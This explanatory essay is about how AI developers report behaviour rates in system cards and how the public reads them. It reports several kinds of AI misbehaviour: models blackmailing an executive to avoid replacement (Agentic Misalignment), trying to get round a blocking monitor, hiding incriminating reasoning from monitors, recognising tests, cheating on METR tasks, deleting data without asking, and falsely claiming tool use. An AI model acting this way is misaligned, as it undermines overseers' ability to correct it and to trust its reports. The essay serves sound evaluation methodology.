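Outsiders who can't rerun a developer's tests have to judge them from the published account, which for a new model is usually the system card the developer publishes at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 both appeared in September 2026. OpenAI's card also includes results from outside testers, among them the UK's AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

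The table below records what the text states beside each result, excluding charts. The rows for Opus 5.5 cover Anthropic's executive summary and launch announcement, which are short by design, so a gap in those rows doesn't mean Anthropic never did the calculation. The number of scenarios in the Opus 5.5 behavioural audit comes from *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026).

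| Result | Prompts and repeats | Settings | Uncertainty | Raw count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra: severe misbehaviour in coding tasks, 0.063% | 54,218 tasks, one new ending each | OpenAI's usual coding software | None | 34 |
| Astra: unintended outcomes in office software, 3.4% | Not stated | No instructions on when to ask the user | None | No |
| Astra: attacks on a planted target, 0% | Not stated | Maximum reasoning effort, no cyber safeguards | None | No |
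| Astra: refusals of known jailbreaks | Fixed set, size not stated | No production safeguards | 95% interval, method not stated | No |
| Astra, tested by Apollo: falsified data labels, 0.17% | One task, 10,000 runs | Baseline instructions | None | 17 |
| Astra, tested by AISI: malicious acts outside the task, 12% | 499 samples | Simulated tools, no mention of internet access in the task's scope | None | 60 |
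| Opus 5.5: election integrity | Not stated | Not stated | "Within the margin of error" | No |
| Opus 5.5: behavioural audit | About 2,000 scenarios | Not stated | None | No |

None of these results includes an error rate for the grader. The table covers eight results from two developers, so it can't show what the industry does in general.

### What readers can work out from the counts

A raw count with its denominator is more useful than most other details because anyone can calculate an interval from it. AISI's 60 cases in 499 samples give a 95% Wilson interval of 9.5% to 15.2%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500, with an interval of 0.1% to 1.4%, a drop too large to be explained by chance. Apollo's 17 cases in 10,000 give an interval of 0.11% to 0.27%, but all the runs repeat one simulated task, so the interval doesn't apply to other tasks.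 Apollo also found that Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model, and OpenAI published that conclusion.

A failure rate of zero is hard to interpret without the number of runs. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model blocks an action and tells the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The text beside the result doesn't give the number of runs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on Astra's rate would be 3% with 100 runs and 0.03% with 10,000. OpenAI does warn that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

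Some claims need far more data than readers can assume was collected. In the office-software tests, agents could make unauthorised purchases or leak data. OpenAI reports that giving models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation further lowered the rate of unintended outcomes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and even a few hundred runs would make that drop convincing. For Astra, it fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. By the power formula given earlier, reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 30,000 independent runs with the policy and 30,000 without it. Running the same tasks both ways could reduce that number. The published table gives neither counts nor intervals, so readers can't tell whether the policy made any difference to Astra.

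Both developers also mention chance when a result is worse but not when a nearby result is better. OpenAI writes that Astra generally improved on image tests and that its decline on hateful content "is not statistically significant", but doesn't say which of the improvements are. In its summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than its predecessor on election integrity, but within the margin of error. It also reports that the model was "slightly more even-handed" on political prompts, without mentioning a margin. Two examples don't establish a pattern, and Anthropic reports other declines without citing chance. Developers can avoid the suspicion of selective reporting by printing the same kind of interval beside every result.

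Even a percentage with a clear meaning can differ between documents. The system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. The launch page may average over several levels of effort, or count a different set of actions. Stating the effort level and which actions count beside each figure would have explained the difference.

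### Half as many flags

The coding result is the best documented of OpenAI's own results. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final turn for each. An automated monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above and Sol 73 times, a reduction of 53%. If the tasks are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so OpenAI's description of "roughly half" is fair as far as random error goes.

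A bigger worry is that the monitor may catch a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. It judges misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. This difference in detection could account for part of the 53% reduction. To account for all of it, the monitor would have to be less than half as sensitive to Astra's misbehaviour as to Sol's.

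False alarms would have the opposite effect. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless task in 5,000, about 11 of each model's flags would be false and the true reduction would be about 63%. Such errors do happen. OpenAI acknowledges that every severity 4 flag so far has been a false alarm or has come from an artificial test of the monitor. People could settle this by labelling a random sample of both models' runs, weighted towards the flagged ones.

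The reported rate also depends on the severity threshold. At severity 1 or 2, which includes overstating success, the monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. Someone who saw only the rate of severe misbehaviour, 0.063% of tasks, would get a very different impression of how often the model did something wrong.

### Should error bars show standard errors or 95% intervals?

Many published results include no measure of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, found that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. Ian Arawjo cites this figure in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. The review covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not developers' system cards, and the figure doesn't show how many of the statistical tests were appropriate.

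Arawjo finds that developers who do draw error bars usually extend them one standard error on each side of the score. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but he argues that readers assume it is nearly certain to. He wants developers to draw 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide, and to label them. METR is the only organisation he found that does so.

Reported uncertainty is often unlabelled or vaguely labelled. According to Arawjo, Scale AI prints a score plus or minus an unexplained number, while Anthropic has labelled its bars "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Readers can't tell from that label whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. The wording also suggests that Anthropic resampled only the repeated answers to each problem, in which case the bars leave out the variation between problems and apply only to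 the problems in the test.

Standard errors are reasonable to report because they are compact, and a reader can combine two of them to get the standard error of a difference, or convert one into an interval at any confidence level. Arawjo agrees that developers should report them and objects only to using them as error bars. But the conversion to an interval fails for rare behaviour, such as the three hits in 50 earlier, where the interval should be lopsided.

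Neither kind of error bar is good for comparing two models by eye. If two independent scores have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is √2, or about 1.41, times as large.

| Bars that just touch | Gap between the scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error each side | 2 standard errors | 0.16 |
| 95% intervals | 3.92 standard errors | 0.006 |

The usual 5% threshold corresponds to a gap of 2.77 standard errors. Readers who check whether error bars overlap will therefore see differences that aren't significant if the bars show standard errors, and will miss significant ones if they show 95% intervals. Missing a difference is the safer mistake when a developer claims an improvement, but not when a developer claims that nothing got worse. A comparison needs an interval for the difference, ideally a paired one. For single rates, a labelled 95% interval is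 the better choice for a chart, and the text should give the count and denominator so that readers can calculate the rate, standard error and interval.

### What the official guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide released on 30 January 2026 and aimed mainly at technical staff who test AI systems. One of the guide's three sections covers analysing and reporting results. NIST's separate report on statistical models, AI 800-3, supplies some of the methods, including the mixed models described earlier. The public could comment on the guide until 31 March. It still seems to be a draft, since an international document that builds on it, published in July, cites the initial version.

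The July document is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The document has one sentence on reporting uncertainty, in a list of common faults to look for while debugging a test. In that sentence, the network asks for "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals" without choosing between them.

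The rest of the document is more demanding than that sentence. In it, the network asks evaluators to repeat each test item, use power analysis to choose the number of items where possible, and check automated graders against human labels on a representative sample. Evaluators should also keep full logs and record which settings they tried and discarded. The network suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final test, so that evaluators don't tune prompts on the same questions that produce the final score.

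Following that last piece of advice increases the standard error, which doubles if the evaluator reports on only a quarter of the items. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. For a rare behaviour, it would be better to write extra prompts for tuning than to take them from the final test.

A third document, STREAM, is a reporting standard for developers that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, initially for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under it, developers should disclose how they built and ran each test, how uncertain the results are and how the results affected their decisions.

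All three documents focus on what models can do. NIST's draft notes that many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. The network explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and *propensity evaluations*, its term for tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most of the advice also applies to behaviour rates, but some of the hardest problems don't arise in the same form for capability tests. An evaluator measuring mathematical skill doesn't need to know how often users will send each problem, or what to publish when a behaviour never appeared. A developer could follow the network's document closely and still report Astra's zeros without a denominator, because it contains no advice to state the number of runs beside the result.

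### Selective reporting

Repeating a test and publishing only the best run makes a model look better than it is, as in the earlier example of five runs. Developers also make less obvious choices that affect the result, starting with the prompts.

OpenAI's hard prompts, for example, come from conversations that existing models handled badly. Suppose an old and a new model each fail every time on 10% of all prompts, with no relation between the two sets of failed prompts. An evaluator who keeps only the prompts on which the old model failed will measure a failure rate of 100% for the old model and 10% for the new one, even though the two are equally unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, where lower refusal rates for earlier models are "expected" because the attacks targeted them. The effect applies equally to the other difficult prompts. Replaying a broad sample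 of past tasks, as OpenAI did for coding, largely avoids the problem.

Developers may also influence what outside testers publish. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release and disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit its summary, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. Nothing suggests that Anthropic removed an unwelcome result. Still, readers can't see what changed between drafts, and they would have less reason for doubt if testers published the counts separately.

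Correcting a published report is acceptable if readers can see the corrections. OpenAI's card has a dated change log. On 9 September 2026 the company removed a comparison chart on metagaming that it considered confusing, and on 22 September it replaced Astra's scores on a set of health tests because of a configuration error. OpenAI also explains that it dropped two older tests of hidden malicious instructions because recent models nearly always pass them. That is a legitimate reason, but unless a developer states it, readers can't tell whether the test was dropped because the new model failed it.

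### Fixing the analysis beforehand

*Preregistration* means writing down a study's plan before collecting the data. The network calls it best practice in its glossary, and its definition includes drafting the results report before testing starts. For a behaviour rate, the plan would state the definition, the source of the prompts, the model version and settings, the number of samples, the grader's instructions, the rule for excluding failed runs, and the main comparison.

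In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, three defensible rules for handling the model's cheating gave time horizons from 11.3 to over 270 hours. An evaluator without a usual rule like METR's could have chosen whichever figure supported the conclusion it wanted.

Evaluators who read outputs discover kinds of misbehaviour that their plan didn't anticipate, and a plan that stopped them from reporting these would do harm. They can report such a finding as exploratory, write a definition for it, and measure its rate on fresh outputs. Using the outputs that led to the discovery would overstate the rate, since the evaluator noticed the behaviour partly because it happened to be common in them.

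Preregistration also does little good if the evaluator can abandon a study without saying so. A public list of planned tests, each with its result or the reason it has none, would let readers see what is missing. Developers may object that such a list reveals unreleased products or helps attackers prepare. They could address most of that concern by depositing the plan with a third party and publishing it with the results.

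### A report of one result

Chandrahas's software condenses a comparison of two models into one line, with the difference, its 95% interval, the p-value and the number of items. One of his examples is a difference of 3.4 percentage points, with an interval of 0.5 to 6.3, p = 0.025 and 1,319 items. That line is enough for the random error, but a behaviour rate also needs a definition, a source of prompts and a check on the grader. A report on the shop's assistant could fit all of this into two paragraphs. The details here are invented:

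> The assistant falsely claimed to have run a search in 40 of 2,000 replies (2.0%, 95% Wilson interval 1.5% to 2.7%). A reply counted if it said the assistant had searched but the log contained no search. Evaluators drew the 2,000 prompts at random from messages sent by a shop's customers in August 2026, with no more than one per customer. They sampled one reply to each from the 1 September version at its default settings, with the search tool available. They fixed the definition, sample size and grader instructions before sampling, and the appendix gives the results for all six behaviours they tested. A grader model flagged 64 replies. Two people, working separately, confirmed 40 of these, rejected 16 and disagreed on eight. Counting all eight would raise the rate to 2.4%. The two readers found no missed cases in a random 1,000 of the 1,936 unflagged replies, so missed cases could raise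 the rate by up to about 0.3 percentage points. The result covers only single replies to this shop's customers in August, not longer conversations, later versions or other shops. The evaluators did not check whether the assistant could recognise the test.

Sampling at most one prompt per customer avoids clusters of messages from the same person. The confidence interval covers only sampling error, so the report separately gives the possible effects of disputed labels and missed cases.

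Reading the replies takes most of the effort. Two people each read 1,064 replies, which at a minute per reply takes about 35 hours in total. Reading only the 64 flagged replies would take them about two hours, but the evaluators would not know how many false claims the grader had missed.

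## How do readers without statistical training understand these results?

Many people learn about an AI test from a headline or chart, without the definition, source of prompts and confidence interval found in a full report. Experiments on reading statistics suggest how people are likely to interpret these summaries. Most of these experiments concern health, weather or politics, and none of those described below used results from AI tests, so we can't be sure how well their findings carry over.

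### Researchers misread confidence intervals too

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a questionnaire to 442 psychology students and 120 researchers. Participants read that a fictional professor had reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, then marked six statements about it as true or false. All six are false under the strict definition, in which the 95% describes the method and not any single interval. The table shows how many people marked each of three statements as true.

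| Statement, shortened | First-year students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The true average is probably not zero | 73% | 86% |
| The true average has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 59% |
| In repeated experiments, the true average would lie between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66% | 58% |

Researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements on average, and first-year students, who had not yet studied the subject, accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six.

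These results look worse than they are. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would accept three on average and reject all six 1.6% of the time, which is close to what happened. The questionnaire had no "don't know" option and no correct statement, so the students' answers may show guessing more than firm beliefs, though researchers who use confidence intervals should not need to guess. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) mention an objection by Miller and Ulrich that some of the statements could be correct.

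For behaviour rates, believing that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate often does little harm. With three hits in 50 samples, the Wilson interval is almost identical to the Bayesian credible interval, which does allow that reading if all rates were equally plausible beforehand. A more serious mistake is to take an interval that includes zero to mean "no effect", as about 30% of students did in a study cited by Hoekstra and colleagues. A reader who makes this mistake would conclude from a small, inconclusive test that two models behave equally well.

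People also misread error bars on charts. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals to adjust a figure on a website. They had to move two averages with error bars until the difference was only just statistically significant. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about error bars and did not properly distinguish 95% intervals from standard errors. The earlier comparison of touching error bars showed that this distinction can change the p-value from 0.16 to 0.006. Since many published researchers can't read such a chart correctly, most newspaper readers probably can't either.

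### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Developers might fear that people will trust them less if they report intervals, and so leave them out. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, on whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

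On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Across the four online experiments, a range slightly reduced trust in the number but had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. Describing the uncertainty in words reduced both kinds of trust more. However, just adding "estimated" to the number did not make people see it as any less certain.

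The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some of the 1,531 participating readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem a little less certain and had no detectable effect on trust.

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around an estimate, with no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the estimate was. Participants apparently noticed the range without taking in its size. But even the widest range extended only about 10% on either side of the estimate. Ranges in AI tests can be far wider, and people might react differently to them.

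In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns looked at what happens when an estimate later turns out to be too optimistic. In December 2020 they told 2,165 people in the UK about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw only an estimate of its safety or effectiveness, and others also saw a confidence interval, with or without an explanation. Later in the survey, most participants read an update with worse results that were still just inside the interval.

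The interval did not make people less willing to have the vaccine, though the version with an explanation slightly lowered perceived safety, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen an interval were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen only the estimate. The result for perceived safety was similar but not quite significant. These later responses are better evidence of understanding than the trust ratings, because people who had seen the interval were also more likely to say the update was what they expected.

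Other studies have found mixed effects on behaviour. A review by Stedtnitz and colleagues cites one in which people were less willing to act on climate change when they saw a range, and another in which uncertain weather forecasts led people to take more sensible precautions. It also reports that people react worst when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts. An AI developer can therefore probably print a numerical interval without losing much trust, though this is less certain when outside experts dispute the whole test, as often happens in this field.

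### A percentage of what?

A percentage can confuse people even without a confidence interval. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 30% of the days for which they make this forecast. Most people in New York chose this answer, but in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day. "The model misbehaves 5% of the time" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean 5% of replies, conversations, users or prompts.

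*Natural frequencies* are counts from one imagined group, and they can make several linked percentages easier to follow. The earlier table of a grader's flags on 10,000 outputs used them to show directly that only 90 of the 288 flags are correct, which is hard to work out from the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested this idea in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), with problems such as working out the chance of cancer after a positive scan. Students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, covering 35 articles, found a smaller improvement, from 4% correct to 24%, so most people still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies. The problems in these experiments required combining several probabilities, so the results don't show that a single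 rate is easier to understand as "20 in 1,000" than as "2%".

Counts can also mislead when the totals differ. In a 1997 study by Yamagishi, people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. A report that uses counts should therefore use the same total throughout.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the five-hour task

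In December 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is about 11 times the lower end. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of its main time-horizon researchers writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, gives no interval. Someone who reads only the headline makes the error of an *ignored interval* and takes a very rough estimate for a precise one. The headline also omits that the model succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time. The article explains this and adds that the horizon falls to 27 minutes for an 80% success rate. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortens the horizon by a factor of almost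 11, which is about the same as the factor between the two ends of the interval.

The five hours refer to how long the task takes a person, but readers can also easily mistake them for how long the model can work alone. A METR author explains this distinction and says that models are usually much faster than people. He adds that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require looking at a screen.

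Some readers notice the interval but use only one end of it. The newsletter Natural 20 reported an estimate of 14.5 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and treated the interval's upper limit of 98 hours, "more than two full work weeks", as alarming. But a high upper limit can mean that a test has too few long tasks to rule out high values. According to The Decoder, METR gave limited data as the likely reason for the upper limit of over 20 hours for Opus 4.5. By April 2026, another newsletter, Understanding AI, gave the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. A reader who looked only at the lower end could have claimed, just as misleadingly, that the new model barely improved on METR's estimate for Opus 4.5.

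A larger test reduces the problem. METR (2026) increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper limit of its interval was much lower. The estimate rose by half an hour, which is far too small a change to matter given how wide the original interval was.

People also read more into the trend than into any single estimate. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) lists as a myth the belief that METR's chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin describes people sharing screenshots of the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the workforce. He argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about this because its tasks are unrealistic. For example, they are scored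 automatically and involve no cooperation with others.

METR's author accepts many of these limits but defends the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months. His defence is reasonable for software and research tasks, because the horizons of different models span such a large range that a factor-of-two error in any one of them hardly changes the slope. His defence doesn't extend to jobs in general. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended work. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

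### A 96% blackmail rate

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models in an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the model manages the company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

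Chance is a minor concern here compared with the test conditions. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model, and 96 cases in 100 give a 95% Wilson interval of about 90% to 98%. Anthropic deliberately gave the models no other way to achieve their goals, and reported that it had not seen this kind of behaviour in real use. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was a test.

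A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a similar scenario in its system card for Claude Opus 4. The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The headline keeps one condition, the threat of removal, but drops the invented company, the compromising secret and the model's lack of alternatives. A reader could easily think that any user who threatens to switch to another model risks blackmail.

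In the terms used earlier, 96% is close to an elicitation probability for one scenario. The rate of blackmail in real use also depends on how often such a situation arises. If one conversation in ten million were like this, and the model behaved the same way, blackmail would occur in about one conversation in ten million, but nobody knows how common such conversations really are. The result still matters even though the scenario is artificial, because a company that plans to give an agent access to its email has good reason to care what the model does in a rare conflict.

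### A million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

TechCrunch's headline was "OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly". The number is a fair calculation, but the headline omits the denominator, ChatGPT's 800 million users, so readers can't tell whether a million is a large share of users or a tiny one. The percentage alone hides how many people are involved. Most people would probably consider 0.15% negligible, yet it represents more people than live in many large cities.

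The figures describe what users wrote, but they are also easy to misread as a rate of misbehaviour by ChatGPT. They don't measure how well the model answered or whether it contributed to anyone's distress. OpenAI reported separately that its updated model gave the desired kind of answer in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The remaining 9% can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to conclude that 108,000 people a week get a bad answer, because a failure rate on deliberately hard prompts doesn't apply to ordinary conversations.

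Detection errors could change the totals considerably. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged only 0.05% of all users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false positives. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the figures.

### Which ways of presenting results help?

Each of these errors can be avoided with a longer sentence.

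| Short version | Error | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 can do five-hour tasks | Ignored interval and dropped condition | Claude Opus 4.5 completes about half of software tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the five hours could be as little as two or as much as 20 |
| AI models blackmail people 96% of the time | Dropped condition | In an invented scenario with no other way to avoid replacement, Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96 of 100 runs |
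| Over a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide | Missing denominator | About 15 in every 10,000 weekly users, or 1.2 million of 800 million, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent |

The numerical range is the part of these sentences with the most direct support. Van der Bles and colleagues and Stedtnitz and colleagues both found that adding one does little to reduce trust. The range can also be brief, because in the vaccine experiment an interval with an explanation worked no better overall than the interval alone.

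Stating rates as counts out of a fixed number makes them easier to combine, but readers may still miss a change. In the vaccine experiment, the reported risk of serious side effects rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. Even among people who had seen only the first estimate, 36% said the new figure was what they had expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that both numbers may simply have seemed small. Readers might also miss the rise in GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools, from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies. Saying that the rate tripled makes the change obvious, but a rise from one case to three is also a tripling, so a report needs both rates as well as the ratio. Adding the expected number of cases, for instance per million conversations, shows how much the change matters in practice.

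The rain study supports stating what a percentage refers to, though it gives clearer evidence that people misunderstand percentages than that this solves the problem. Gigerenzer and colleagues did not test whether people understand an AI result better when the headline mentions that the scenario was artificial. But readers seem unlikely to work that out for themselves, so the case for mentioning it doesn't depend on an experiment.

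An error bar can be replaced with separate dots, each marking a possible outcome. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) tested such plots by having people decide when to leave for a bus. People who saw 50 dots for possible arrival times earned about 97% of the best possible payoff, around 5 percentage points more than people who were shown no uncertainty. For Opus 4.5, 20 dots could represent METR's resampled estimates, with about 19 of them between 1 hour 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes. Readers would then find it hard to overlook the uncertainty or treat the upper end as typical. But the dots would show only uncertainty about the horizon, so a second plot would be needed to show that the model fails half of the tasks of that length. It could show, for example, ten five-hour tasks with five marked as failures.

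## What can a single transcript or an explanation show that a rate cannot?

If a developer claims that its model never pretends to have run a search, one genuine transcript in which it does so refutes the claim by proving that the behaviour is possible. Clean outputs cannot prove that the behaviour is impossible, however many are collected.

A transcript also shows how serious the behaviour was. A rate counts every output in the behaviour class equally, so the same 2% rate could come from false claims to have looked up a shop's opening hours or from false claims to have checked whether two medicines are safe together. An evaluator can grade outputs by severity, as OpenAI does on its scale from 0 to 4, but someone has to read outputs to design such a scale. A single catastrophic action may be enough to stop a release, even if the rate is tiny.

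Reading a transcript can also suggest a cause. Suppose the search tool returned an error just before the model falsely claimed to have searched. An evaluator might guess that failed searches trigger the false claims. Testing this takes more samples, so the evaluator could run the same prompt 200 times with a working tool and 200 times with a broken one. Two false claims with the working tool and 60 with the broken one would support the guess.

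This depends on the transcript being genuine and complete. A screenshot can leave out an earlier message in which the user told the model to invent a search. Rerunning the prompt doesn't always show whether the transcript can be trusted, because a rare behaviour may not reappear even in 100 reruns. A full log, with the model version, settings and tool outputs, is much better evidence than a failed attempt to reproduce the answer.

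### One wrong answer

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because the chatbot on the airline's website had given him wrong information about a discounted fare. The passenger had a screenshot of the answer. Showing that the chatbot was right in 99.9% of conversations might have helped Air Canada argue that it had taken reasonable care, but the passenger would still have received a wrong answer and paid the higher fare.

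A low rate of bad answers is a good reason to keep offering a service, but it doesn't compensate the people who received those answers, and halving the rate later helps only future users.

### A high rate and no transcript

The reverse problem arises when the rate is high but nobody has a record of the particular case. Philosophers and lawyers call this the *problem of statistical evidence*. A standard thought experiment comes from the American law professor Charles Nesson, who published a version in 1979. Twenty-four of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard together, and one refuses to take part. A film shows this, but nobody can tell from it which prisoner refused. Prosecutors charge one of the 25, chosen at random, with murder.

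The probability that he is guilty is 24/25, or 96%. Most people think a court should not convict him on this evidence. Yet in a case without such a film, many would accept the testimony of an eyewitness who is right only 90% of the time. If so, something other than the probability of guilt must matter, and there are several accounts of what it is.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence about an individual needs a causal connection to what that individual did. If the witness saw the prisoner attack the guard, the attack caused the testimony, but the figure of 24 in 25 seems to have no such connection to this prisoner. One difficulty is that if he did take part, that is one reason the number is 24 and not 23.

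In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed testing evidence for *sensitivity*, meaning whether it would have been different if the defendant were innocent. The film would still show 24 attackers, but an honest witness would probably have named someone else. They also argue that sensitivity matters in practice, because if courts convicted on the 96% alone, refusing to join the attack would barely protect a prisoner from conviction, and the law would give him little reason to refuse. However, some good evidence fails the test. Someone who drops a bag down a rubbish chute has good reason to believe it reached the bottom, but would believe the same if it had got stuck.

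Martin Smith's account depends on what would need explaining if the evidence were misleading. If the witness is wrong, there must be some reason, such as bad light or a lie, whereas nothing needs explaining if the prisoner turns out to be the one who refused, because one of the 25 must have refused. DNA evidence is awkward for this view, since many people think a strong DNA match should count, even though a false match with a stranger could be a coincidence.

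Others doubt that the difference is real. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that all evidence rests on generalisations, and the witness's 90% is also a rate over many identifications. On this view, a court that accepts the witness and rejects the 96% is choosing to make more mistakes. None of these accounts is generally accepted. The incentive argument seems the strongest, because it explains why a court should care about the difference even if the probabilities favour conviction.

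Suppose that an AI assistant falsely claims to have run a search in 96% of its answers about prices, and that a customer with no record of the conversation asks the shop for compensation. The rate makes the complaint believable, but it would still be 96% if this customer had received one of the honest answers. A complete log would meet Thomson's condition because the conversation caused it, Enoch and colleagues' because it would read differently if the assistant had answered honestly, and Smith's because an error in it would need an explanation, such as tampering. Companies therefore have good reason to keep logs and let customers see their own, since the company often has the only copy.

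### Does stated reasoning show what drove an answer?

A log can prove what a model wrote without showing why the model wrote it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, looks like an explanation of the answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of this kind. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, both of which are now old models.

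*Lie to Me* (2026) checked the reasoning and the final answer separately. Three models showed an extreme gap between the two.

| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

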